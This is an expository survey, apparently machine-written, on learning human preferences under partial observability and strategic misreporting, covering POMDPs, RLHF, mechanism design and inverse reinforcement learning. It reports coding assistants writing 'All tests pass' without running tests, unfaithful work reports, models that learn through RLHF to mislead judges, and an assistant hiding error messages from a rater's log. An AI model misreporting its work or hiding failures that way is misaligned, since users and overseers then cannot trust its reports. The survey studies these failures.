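# Learning what agents want when they see only part of the world and may misreport

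## The problem and the concepts it needs

An automated system that acts for people has to find out what they want. It can ask them, which is called elicitation, or infer what they want from what they do for their own reasons. School-matching systems ask families to rank schools, recommender systems count clicks, and companies that build chatbots pay people to compare pairs of answers. In all these cases, people see only part of what they judge, and they may misreport what they want to influence the outcome. Economists began studying misreporting in the 1970s, in a field called mechanism design. The mathematics of acting on partial information comes from operations research and artificial intelligence.

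Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to repair a program, goes away, and comes back to a message that includes the line "All tests pass." She clicks the thumbs-up. The click is invented, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found the line in one of the 5,851 work sessions they studied for *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. None of the twelve actions in the matching part of the log ran a test. The assistant had only searched the test files for text.

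Summaries this thin are normal. In that study, the median session had 59 actions, the median summary had four claims, and a summary referred on average to about one action in eleven. A summary that mentioned everything would be as long as the log, so omission alone proves little. But much of what summaries omit is hard to guess. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model questions about 37 coding tasks. The model scored 52.0% on them with only the assistant's reports and 92.7% with the full record. Some reports are also wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the records and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In another case they describe, an assistant wrote that its change would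 create some missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

Three gaps can open between the work and the effects of the developer's click. A belief gap lies between what is true and what the person judging believes. The developer has one because she believes that the program passed its tests, when nobody ran them. A reporting gap lies between what she prefers and what she reports. She has no reporting gap if she clicked because she liked what she thought she had got, but she does if she marks good work down because she wants her firm to buy a rival product. An answer chosen like that, for its effect on the decision, is a misreport. A decision gap lies between the reports and what someone does with them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train models on users'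 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such training can open a decision gap because it pools one person's clicks with those of strangers who may want something else, and applies the result to work that nobody has rated.

Distinguishing these gaps is useful because fixing one can leave the others in place. Showing the developer the full log would correct her belief but wouldn't remove a grudge, and a rule that made honesty her best policy wouldn't correct an honest mistake. A thumbs-up is a single bit, so the gaps all look the same in the data.

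Economists call the party with private information the agent. The principal is the party that sets the rules and wants to learn that information. Here the developer is the agent and the company that trains the coding assistant is the principal. Programmers also call the coding assistant an "agent", so we call it the "assistant" to avoid confusion.

### What an agent wants and what it can see

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Only comparisons between the numbers matter, so adding ten to all of them doesn't change the agent's behavior. When outcomes unfold step by step, the number at each step is usually called a reward, and the agent cares about the total over time, often giving later rewards less weight.

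An agent under partial observability receives signals about the state of the world but does not observe the state itself. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function, a set of possible observations and an observation function O. T gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the action (this is what "Markov" means). The reward function gives the agent's immediate reward. O gives the probability of each observation once an action has led to a given state.

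Since the agent cannot see the state, it carries a belief b, a probability for every state, and revises it as it goes. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum is the chance that the action led to s′, the factor O measures how well s′ fits the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four squares with a goal on the third. The other three squares look identical, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. The agent starts out equally likely to be on any of those three. It moves east and does not see the goal. The move had a one in three chance of ending on the goal, but the observation rules that out, so the rescaled belief is 0.10 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. After another eastward move without seeing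 the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to about 0.74.

That calculation is correct because the agent knows the true odds of slipping. To judge the software as accurately, the developer would have to know how often assistants write "All tests pass" without running any tests, and few people know this. In their model of a human rater, Lang and colleagues let the rater's belief be any probability distribution, accurate or not.

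In a textbook POMDP, the actor sees only part of the state. Rating reverses this in the model of Lang and colleagues, where the assistant sees the full state and the human judge gets only observations. The learner also lacks information. It cannot see the agent's utility, which is what it is trying to learn, and often it cannot see the agent's actions either. For example, a company that collects ratings may not know whether the rater opened the log or only glanced at the message. Myerson (2007), in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the economists' names for these problems. Adverse selection is the problem of getting people to share private information honestly, and moral hazard is the problem of getting them to make efforts that others cannot easily monitor.

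An agent may also be unsure of its own utility. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) covers agents who act on a running estimate of their rewards. The analysis assumes that the average error of that estimate shrinks towards zero over time, which doesn't hold for someone whose tastes never settle.

### From choices to utilities

People do not pick their favourite every time. The usual way to allow for this is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the better option wins more often, and more often still when the difference is large:

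P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

Here u is utility and β, zero or above, measures how reliably choices follow it. If a thorough repair is worth 2 to the developer and a sloppy one is worth 1, she picks the thorough repair 73% of the time with β = 1, about 95% with β = 3, and half the time with β = 0. If she cannot see which repair is which, she compares their expected utilities under her beliefs, so her choices reflect any mistakes in those beliefs as well as her preferences.

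A learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer utilities from choices. A 73% choice rate implies that β times the difference in utility is 1, but it does not determine the two factors separately. Someone who cares a little and chooses carefully can therefore have the same choice rate as someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly. The zero point of utility is also undetermined, since pairwise comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These are problems of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true utility function.

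*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same exponential formula to more than explicit comparisons. It treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options for the person.

Boltzmann rationality is wrong as a description of people, and the researchers who use it know this. Lang and colleagues call it false in practice but keep it as an optimistic assumption, expecting real raters to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they analyse. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) goes further, arguing that if the formula cannot explain what people do even when researchers know the reward, they will never be able to infer the right reward from behaviour alone. The worry seems justified for systematic errors. Random errors average out over many choices, but a learner that relies on the formula will mistake a consistent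 bias for a preference.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the formula to work on language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow users' instructions.
2. They collect human preferences, typically by having people compare two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to them. Its scores should make the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula above, with β set to 1 (statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model).
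3. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for straying too far from the model they started with. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may exploit flaws in the reward model and get no better at what people want. Lambert calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective". Alongside RLHF, developers now refine their models on tasks whose answers a program can check, so those tasks need no human rater.

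### Rules that make honesty pay

A mechanism is a rule that turns reports into a decision and sometimes payments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a system in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. School lotteries and RLHF both fit this description.

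A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two options is an example. A mechanism is incentive-compatible, a broader term, if truthful reporting is each agent's best choice, either whatever the others report or when the others are truthful. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies strategyproofness to RLHF. It assumes that each rater may answer as if she had a different reward function. The training method is strategyproof if, whatever the other raters answer, she likes the final model on average at least as much when she answers from her real reward function as when she misreports.

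Myerson's lecture gives a small example of a mechanism that fails the looser test. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $20 or $100, all equally likely, and each knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values, and if the buyer reports the higher one, they trade at the price halfway between the two. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 and says so sells for $10 or $50, for an expected profit of $30. If he claims $80 instead, he sells only to the $100 buyer, but at $90, which raises his expected profit to $45, so he lies.

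The revelation principle makes mechanisms much easier to analyse when agents may lie in this way. For any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, meaning a situation in which no agent can gain by changing strategy alone, a designer can build another mechanism with the same outcome in which everyone reports honestly. The new mechanism submits each agent's best lie on the agent's behalf. In the example, the $0 seller claims $80, and the buyer still does best by being honest. A new mediator could ask for true values and enter $80 for the seller whatever he says. The trades and prices would stay the same, and the seller would gain nothing by lying. If he could still profit by deceiving the new mediator, he could have profited by changing his lie to the old one, so the old situation would not have been an equilibrium.

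A designer who wants to know what any mechanism, however complicated, could achieve in equilibrium therefore needs to examine only the honest ones. Even the best honest mechanism may be disappointing. When the mechanism enters $80 for the $0 seller, he never sells to the $20 buyer, though both could gain. Myerson works out a better plan that treats buyer and seller alike, but it still misses a worthwhile trade one time in twelve. The Academy also cautions that a mechanism with a good honest equilibrium may have bad equilibria too, and the participants may end up in one of those. Strategyproofness would largely settle that worry, but in quite general settings without payments, only dictatorship is strategyproof.

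### What the evidence can establish

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the outcome of one existing RLHF method almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, the rater overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. A worst-case proof like this shows only that a bad case exists under its assumptions, and no theorem can be used to determine whether real raters behave this way.

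Controlled experiments can identify causes because the researcher changes one thing and knows the right answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a language model's answers. After RLHF the model was no better at the tasks, yet the judges' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and 18.3% on a programming test. The result applies to those judges under that time pressure, with models that are now old, and judges with more time might do better.

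Records of deployed systems show what happens outside the laboratory and how often, and they revealed the thin summaries. But they seldom contain anyone's true utility, so a misreport and an unusual taste can look the same. Reading the records can also introduce errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model decide whether the log supported each claim in a summary. On a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% and a human coder accepted 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

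In a repeated survey, researchers ask the same people the same question more than once to test whether they have a stable preference to learn. If a person's answers differ, researchers can't tell from repetition alone whether the person changed their mind or answered carelessly. Consistent answers can also mislead, because the person may have told the same lie each time.

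## Theory: inferring utilities from answers and actions

We assume for now that people answer questions as truthfully as they can and act without regard to who is watching. Their answers are easier to interpret than their actions, but people will tolerate only so many questions.

### When a question is worth asking

A system must choose between two options for a user. Option A is worth 10 to type 1 users and nothing to type 2 users. Option B is worth 6 to everyone. The two types are equally common. If the system asks nothing, A has an expected value of 5 and B has 6, so it picks B. If it asks the user her type and gets a perfect answer, it picks A for type 1 and B for type 2, for an average of 8. Asking therefore adds 2 to the expected value, and the system should ask when the time and bother of answering take away less than 2.

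Suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time, since even honest people sometimes misunderstand questions. After "type 1", A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the system picks A. After "type 2", A is worth only 2, so it picks B and gets 6. Each answer comes up half the time, so the average is 7, and the question is worth 1 because the system would get 6 without asking. At 60% accuracy the question is worthless, because even after "type 1" A is worth 6, no better than B.

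Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, extends this reasoning to long series of questions. The user's utility function is the hidden state of a POMDP, and it never changes, since asking does not alter what she likes. The system can either ask a question or take a decision, which ends the process. Its belief P is a probability distribution over utility functions, and it updates P by Bayes' rule after every answer. The value of having belief P is

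V(P) = max { EU(d*, P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σᵣ Pr(r | q, P) V(Pᵣ) ] }

Here EU(d*, P) is the expected utility of the best decision available under P, c(q) is the cost of question q, Pᵣ is the belief after answer r, and γ discounts the future. The system keeps asking while the second term is larger.

Boutilier's questions are "standard gambles". The system asks the user whether she would rather have some outcome for certain or a lottery that gives her the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst one otherwise. If utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and she prefers the certain outcome, its utility is at least 0.7. The model allows for a fixed rate of wrong answers in each direction.

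V appears on both sides of the formula, so the value of a question includes whatever later questions could add. A system that looks only one question ahead misses this. In the 80% example, suppose the first answer was "type 2", which leaves a 0.2 probability of type 1. A "type 1" answer to a second question would only raise that to 0.5, and the system would still pick B, so one more question alone is worth nothing. Two "type 1" answers in a row would raise it to 0.8 and make A better than B by 2. If the errors are independent, this happens 16% of the time, so the two questions together are worth 0.16 × 2 = 0.32.

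Boutilier gives a larger example, in which a user loves two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring. The system does not know which two, but it can also recommend a safe seventh outcome. No single answer narrows down the pair enough to make one of the six a better choice, so the one-step system recommends the safe outcome without asking anything. The full method asks several questions and finds what the user loves.

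Planning ahead takes a lot of computing time, though. With four outcomes and six possible decisions, the main computation took more than three hours on a desktop computer of the time. After that, the program needed only hundredths of a second to choose each question. But its approximation of V was crude, and Boutilier reports that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

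### Doing without a prior

The POMDP method needs a prior: the probability of every possible utility function before the first question. For a new product or a new group of users, nobody may have one. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, use only the set U of utility functions that the user's answers have not ruled out. The maximum regret of an option x is the most that the user could lose by getting x instead of her favourite:

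MR(x) = max over u in U, and over options x′, of [ u(x′) − u(x) ]

The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the example, A has a maximum regret of 6, because a type 2 user would get 0 when she could have had 6. B has a maximum regret of 4, which occurs if the user is type 1. So the system recommends B, as before, but without using the fact that the types are equally common.

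Questions then shrink U until the regret is tolerable. In the most successful strategy in that work, each question is about the feature with the least certain utility in either the current recommendation or the rival option that would cause the most regret. The question is whether that utility is above or below the middle of its range. In a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations, 80 such questions cut the worst-case loss from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2%. A simpler strategy of always asking about the utility with the widest range overall did much worse because it used questions on cars that nobody could rent.

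Minimax regret is attractive because it guarantees a limit on how far the user's result can fall short of the best option. A user who follows a Bayesian recommendation may do well on average but still miss out on a lot of money, and Boutilier and colleagues mention that procurement clients have complained about this. Critics find minimax regret too cautious. Adding a third option can also change which of the first two it recommends, even though it doesn't recommend the third.

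Mistaken answers are a bigger problem. The simulated users in the car-rental test always answered accurately. An answer that is right only 80% of the time rules nothing out, so in the two-option example the regret of B would stay at 4 no matter how many questions the system asked. A method that allows for wrong answers has to use probabilities again.

### Language models as interviewers

Few people will answer 80 questions about lotteries to rent a car. Language models can ask in ordinary words and make sense of free-form replies, but they are surprisingly bad at choosing what to ask next. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, found that even good models propose guesses that contradict earlier answers, and become overconfident too soon. Their remedy takes most of the planning away from the model. At each turn, the program has the language model list possible answers to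 the puzzle, discards any that conflict with the conversation so far, and has the model propose candidate questions. It then asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H[answer to q] − average over θ of H[answer to q, given θ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and θ is what the questioner is trying to learn. The second term penalises questions whose answers would be unpredictable even to someone who knew θ. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a game in which the questioner has to guess a famous person. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is very uncertain, but it would be almost as uncertain if the questioner already knew who the person was, so it reveals almost nothing about the person's identity.

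In the game 20 Questions, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over just prompting the model to ask good questions. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, success at guessing celebrities rose from 45% to 86%. When GPT-4o used its own judgement to pick the most informative question from the same kind of candidates, it succeeded 50% of the time. The method also improved film recommendations for 200 users simulated by language models.

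Information gain differs from Boutilier's value of information. If option B were worth 11 to both types, a perfect answer about the user's type would still provide one bit of information, but it would have no value because the system would choose B anyway. The difference matters for an assistant whose user has limited patience, but not in 20 Questions, where the aim is to identify θ.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to the POMDP formulation. The hidden state is how a new user likes things explained, such as formally or casually, and with or without worked examples. The program learns from other people's complete profiles which tastes go together. When a user rejects a conversational tone, it infers that she probably wants formal definitions and asks about those next. The researchers scored the resulting explanations on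 a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's tastes. After five questions the program reached 80.8%, against 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. A model that was only prompted to ask questions scored between 18% and 31%.

But one baseline asked no questions and assumed that every user had the average tastes of the population. It averaged about 75.5% over the four test sets. So five well-chosen questions added about five points, and most of the score came from knowing what other people like. These users were simulated too, and they answered consistently, which real people often don't.

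The results with real people are discouraging. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, such as variants of the trolley problem. Another model, GPT-5, predicted each person's choices from the transcripts with 40.0% accuracy. It scored 39.2% with no information about the person, and always guessing the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7%. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than a fixed list. The sample is small, but the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about three points.

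The transcripts helped the model guess participants' Myers–Briggs personality types, but they seldom contained anything that bore on the dilemmas. For 85% of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues audited, the auditor (also a language model) found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviewer had asked about ten broad areas of psychology without knowing which decisions would follow so, in Boutilier's terms, it chose its questions without regard to their value for the decision. An interviewer that knew the decisions in advance might do better, but this experiment did not test one.

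### Learning from what people do

People act far more often than they answer questions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this by looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. When the person sees only part of the world, the learner has to reconstruct her beliefs as well. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, do this for robots that learn from expert demonstrations. In outline, the procedure is:

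1. Convert each demonstration, a record of observations and actions, into a sequence of beliefs by applying Bayes' rule at every step.
2. Add up the features of the situations that the expert went through, such as time spent on the road, weighting each possible state by its probability under the belief.
3. Guess a reward function by giving each feature a weight, and compute a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for that reward.
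4. Compare the features that this policy collects with the expert's, adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and return to step 3 until they match.

Infinitely many combinations of reward and policy may pass this test. Djeumou and colleagues choose the policy with the highest causal entropy. It acts as randomly as it can while still passing the test, so it adds no patterns that the demonstrations don't support.

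Step 3 takes most of the computing time. When an agent can see everything, the best action depends only on the current state. Under partial observability, it may depend on everything the agent has observed, and a search for the best policy can get stuck at one that is better only than similar policies. Djeumou and colleagues solve a series of simpler linear problems, each approximating the original problem near the previous solution. This guarantees only a local optimum, but it handles tens of thousands of states, while most earlier methods handled tens. Their method also lets the designer supply rules such as "do not steer off the road while reaching the target", which help most when demonstrations are few.

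Another difficulty is that the expert may see more than the learner. In that case, even a robot that knew the true reward might have to behave differently from the expert, for example by slowing down at a corner that the expert could see around.

The procedure requires the learner to know in advance the possible states, how actions change them, how likely each observation is in each state, and which features might matter. Step 1 also assumes that the expert's beliefs are correct given what she has observed.

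### Beliefs and utilities look alike

That last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the probability of rain times the harm of getting wet exceeds the bother of carrying it. Anna thinks the chance of rain is 0.2 and rates the harm at 10. Bea thinks it is 0.5 and rates the harm at 4. Both products are 2, so both women carry an umbrella whenever the bother is below 2. An observer could never tell them apart by watching when they carry umbrellas, even over years in which the bother varied from day to day.

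The difference matters when someone else decides for them. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.2 and the bother of carrying an umbrella is 1. An assistant that knows the true odds should hand Anna an umbrella, since her expected harm without one is 2. It should let Bea leave without one, because her expected harm is only 0.8 and she carries an umbrella only because she overestimates the chance of rain. If the assistant assumes that both have correct beliefs, it will conclude that Bea hates rain as much as Anna does.

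*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour can reveal beliefs if the rewards are known. For example, professional tennis players presumably want to win, so their choice of serves shows how they think each serve affects their chances. Behaviour can also reveal rewards if the beliefs are known or the analyst assumes they are accurate. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even if the model fits the behaviour perfectly. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the learner has separated rewards from beliefs.

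Even correct beliefs and unlimited data leave some ambiguity. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a theorem shows that behaviour determines a reward function only up to "shaping". Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ again discounts the future. The agent gets a bonus of Φ for arriving somewhere and pays it back on leaving. Over a long run, everything cancels except the value of Φ at the start, which no action can change, so r and r′ lead to the same behaviour.

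They may produce different behaviour in a new environment, because the expected bonus depends on where actions lead. This difference can help identify the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. A change in circumstances also helps in the umbrella example. If both women read a forecast of 50% and trust it, Anna will now put up with a bother of up to 5, while Bea will still put up with only 2.

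### Agents who are rational about the wrong world

Inverse rational control is a method for learning an agent's beliefs and rewards together. In *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), Wu, Schrater and Pitkow assume that an animal does the best it can according to its own model of the world, which may be mistaken. Their test case is a foraging task with two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. Coloured lights give unreliable hints about whether a box contains food. The animal can wait, walk between the boxes, or press a button to open one.

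The learner starts with a guess about the animal's model and costs, and works out how such an animal would behave. It then uses the recorded cues and actions to estimate what the animal believed at each moment, adjusts the guess to make the recorded behaviour more probable, and repeats. This is a version of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which never makes the fit worse but may stop at a solution that is only locally best. To keep the computation manageable, Wu and colleagues divide beliefs into a limited number of levels. They reasonably assume that an animal is unlikely to distinguish 70% confidence from 80%.

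In the simulation, food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 per time step, but the agent assumed 0.2. It was also wrong about how fast food disappeared and how informative the lights were. Pressing the button subtracted 0.3 of a food reward, and each move subtracted 0.2. Wu and colleagues report that the method recovered both the agent's mistaken model and its rewards.

The method can tell beliefs from costs despite the umbrella problem because the lights and the passing of time keep changing the agent's beliefs while its costs stay the same, so the two affect the data differently. It also relies on the strong assumptions that the agent understands the structure of the task and is wrong only about the numbers, and that the learner sees every cue the agent sees. The test was favorable to the method because the simulated agent obeyed the method's assumptions, whereas a real animal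 might forget or fail to plan.

Recovery from behaviour is not always this clean. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) allows for an agent's model of the world being only partly identifiable, and examines which actions remain possible given what the learner cannot rule out. For safety, that range of possible actions may be more useful than a single best guess.

### When the learner misses part of the action

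The learner often lacks the full record of the agent's actions that we have assumed so far. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) treats differences between what the expert and the learner can observe as a design problem in their own right. For example, a warehouse camera may not cover one aisle. If a worker walks in at one end and comes out at the other two minutes later, she may have checked a shelf or stopped for a rest.

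The learner cannot treat the gap as two minutes of nothing. For each candidate reward R, it has to consider everything she might have done:

P(seen | R) = Σ P(seen, hidden | R), summed over all possible hidden paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the gap, but if each state depends only on the previous state and action, a computer can do the sum one step at a time, which keeps it manageable. Expectation–maximisation works here too: the learner uses its current estimate of the reward to guess what happened in the aisle, re-estimates the reward from the completed record, and repeats. The learner needs to know how people can move through the part it can't see.

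This is somewhat circular, because the learner uses its estimate of the reward to fill the gaps, then uses the filled gaps to estimate the reward. The circularity does little harm if the gaps are random and the worker does the same things on camera as off it. But if she only ever rests in the hidden aisle, the learner's estimate of how much she values rest will come mostly from its assumptions. If the learner also doesn't know what the worker saw, it has to sum over her possible beliefs, which brings back the umbrella problem. Ratings of partly seen behaviour are ambiguous in a different way.

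### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

All these methods assume that the agent is more or less rational, but people are not, and their errors are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to learn both what she wants and how she goes wrong.

In this model, a person has a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases. The observer knows exactly what she does in every state, but sees neither p nor R. A pair (p, R) is compatible if p(R) produces her actual behaviour. The first result is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because p could be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces what she does.

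So the observer cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever policy it adopts on her behalf, some compatible reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if one action is worth 1 and another −1, and the observer cannot tell which is which, choosing wrongly loses 2, and even flipping a coin loses 1 on average.

This is unsurprising with no assumptions about the planner. Scientists usually escape from such results by preferring simple explanations, and the main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann is to argue that simplicity does not help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Once a program contains the person's behaviour, it takes only a few more lines to produce any of these:

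| Reward | Planner | Applied to Anna and her umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Ignores rewards | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She carries the umbrella because she likes carrying it at exactly those times |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst action |

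The sensible explanation, that she dislikes getting wet and has certain biases, needs a longer program because it has to describe the biases. The opposite explanation, that she loves getting wet and pursues this goal in exactly the wrong way, needs a program of about the same length.

The mirror image predicts the same behaviour in every environment, so more observation can't rule it out. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, and a physicist can use either to make predictions. But the difference matters to an assistant that acts on Anna's preferences, because it should keep her dry under one theory of her preferences and soak her under the other.

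The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first result. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their claim is false in some contrived languages. They argue that it holds in any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. They also grant that inverse reinforcement learning works well on many well-specified problems, but argue that this is because someone has already assumed something about the planner.

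### What breaks the tie

Inferring rewards requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. One is Boltzmann rationality with a positive β, which assumes that agents choose better options more often. This rules out the mirror-image explanation, in which an agent has the opposite preferences and tends to choose what it likes least. But it does not describe people accurately, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites evidence that even a slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to badly wrong rewards.

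*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. A learner that knows what someone is trying to achieve can see how she falls short, and use this to infer her goals in other tasks. In a driving task, for instance, researchers estimated people's skill by assuming that they did not want to hit obstacles. Similarly, one could offer Anna and Bea a cash prize for betting correctly on the weather and infer their beliefs from their bets. This approach still relies on assumptions, though they are easier to defend. Someone has to specify the reward in the known tasks, and people must make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, which may not hold if someone who bets carefully for money is careless about umbrellas.

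People manage this sort of inference every day. They often agree about when someone is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share many normative assumptions. A learner could try to acquire these assumptions, for example by asking people which of their own choices they consider mistakes.

The theorem still applies when the learner asks questions, because answering is also an action. If Bea says that she expects rain and does not much mind getting wet, her words fit a planner that makes her say what she thinks just as well as one that makes her say the opposite. A learner can treat her answer as evidence about her preferences only if it has already assumed something about how she turns preferences into words. The simplest such assumption is that she is honest.

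## Theory: feedback from raters who see only part of what happened

Honest feedback can mislead a learner if the person giving it is wrong about what happened. Lang and colleagues study a rater who is otherwise close to ideal. She has fixed preferences, forms a definite belief about whatever she can't see, and compares as many pairs of results as the learner wants.

### What the training rewards

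The assistant's work is a sequence of states s. Its return G(s) is the total reward the rater would give it if she could see everything. What she actually sees is a record o, such as a log file. Her belief B(s | o) is the probability she gives to each sequence s after reading o, so she expects a return of

(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

When she compares two records, she follows the Boltzmann formula with these expected returns in place of utilities.

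Standard RLHF ignores her limited view and treats her choice between two logs as a choice between the two pieces of work behind them. That would do no harm if she saw everything, because unlimited comparisons would then determine G up to an added constant. When she sees only logs, the comparisons determine a different function:

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

Here O(s) is the log that s leaves, so G_obs measures how good the work looks to her. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, when it should search for the one with the highest average G, written J. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, has the same problem.

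This derivation requires that the same events always produce the same log, though different events may also produce identical logs. It also doesn't cover assistants that tell the rater how things went, like the one that wrote "All tests pass."

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For any sequence s, the rater's overestimation error E⁺ and underestimation error E⁻ are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

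E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At most one of them is above zero. Averaging each over everything a policy does gives the policy's own errors, Ē⁺ and Ē⁻.

Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures, neither of which requires the assistant to intend anything. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, which here is the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher than the reference's, meaning that the rater overrates it more and it looks better to her. A policy shows overjustification if its Ē⁻ and J are both lower than the reference's, meaning that the rater underrates it less but the work is worse.

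Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about what she did, but they have no time left to plan.

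Their main theorem concerns a truly best policy π* that does not have the highest J_obs, and a policy π_obs that has the highest J_obs but is not truly best. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, π_obs must, relative to π*, show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. Since E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) always equals G_obs(s) − G(s), the averages satisfy

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

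Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. This difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so Ē⁺ must rise or Ē⁻ must fall. A rise in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The theorem does not show how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or how much worse it is. It also gives no simple test for a single policy. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which raters overestimate the best policy, and others in which training produces a poor policy that raters underestimate.

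### Hiding errors

In their first worked example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. The rater reads only the log. The drivers are worth 1 to her, a working CUDA installation adds another 10, and a failed one takes away 5. The assistant can also keep error messages out of the log by adding a short instruction to the command. If it does this and the installation fails, she loses a further r, because she dislikes hidden failures.

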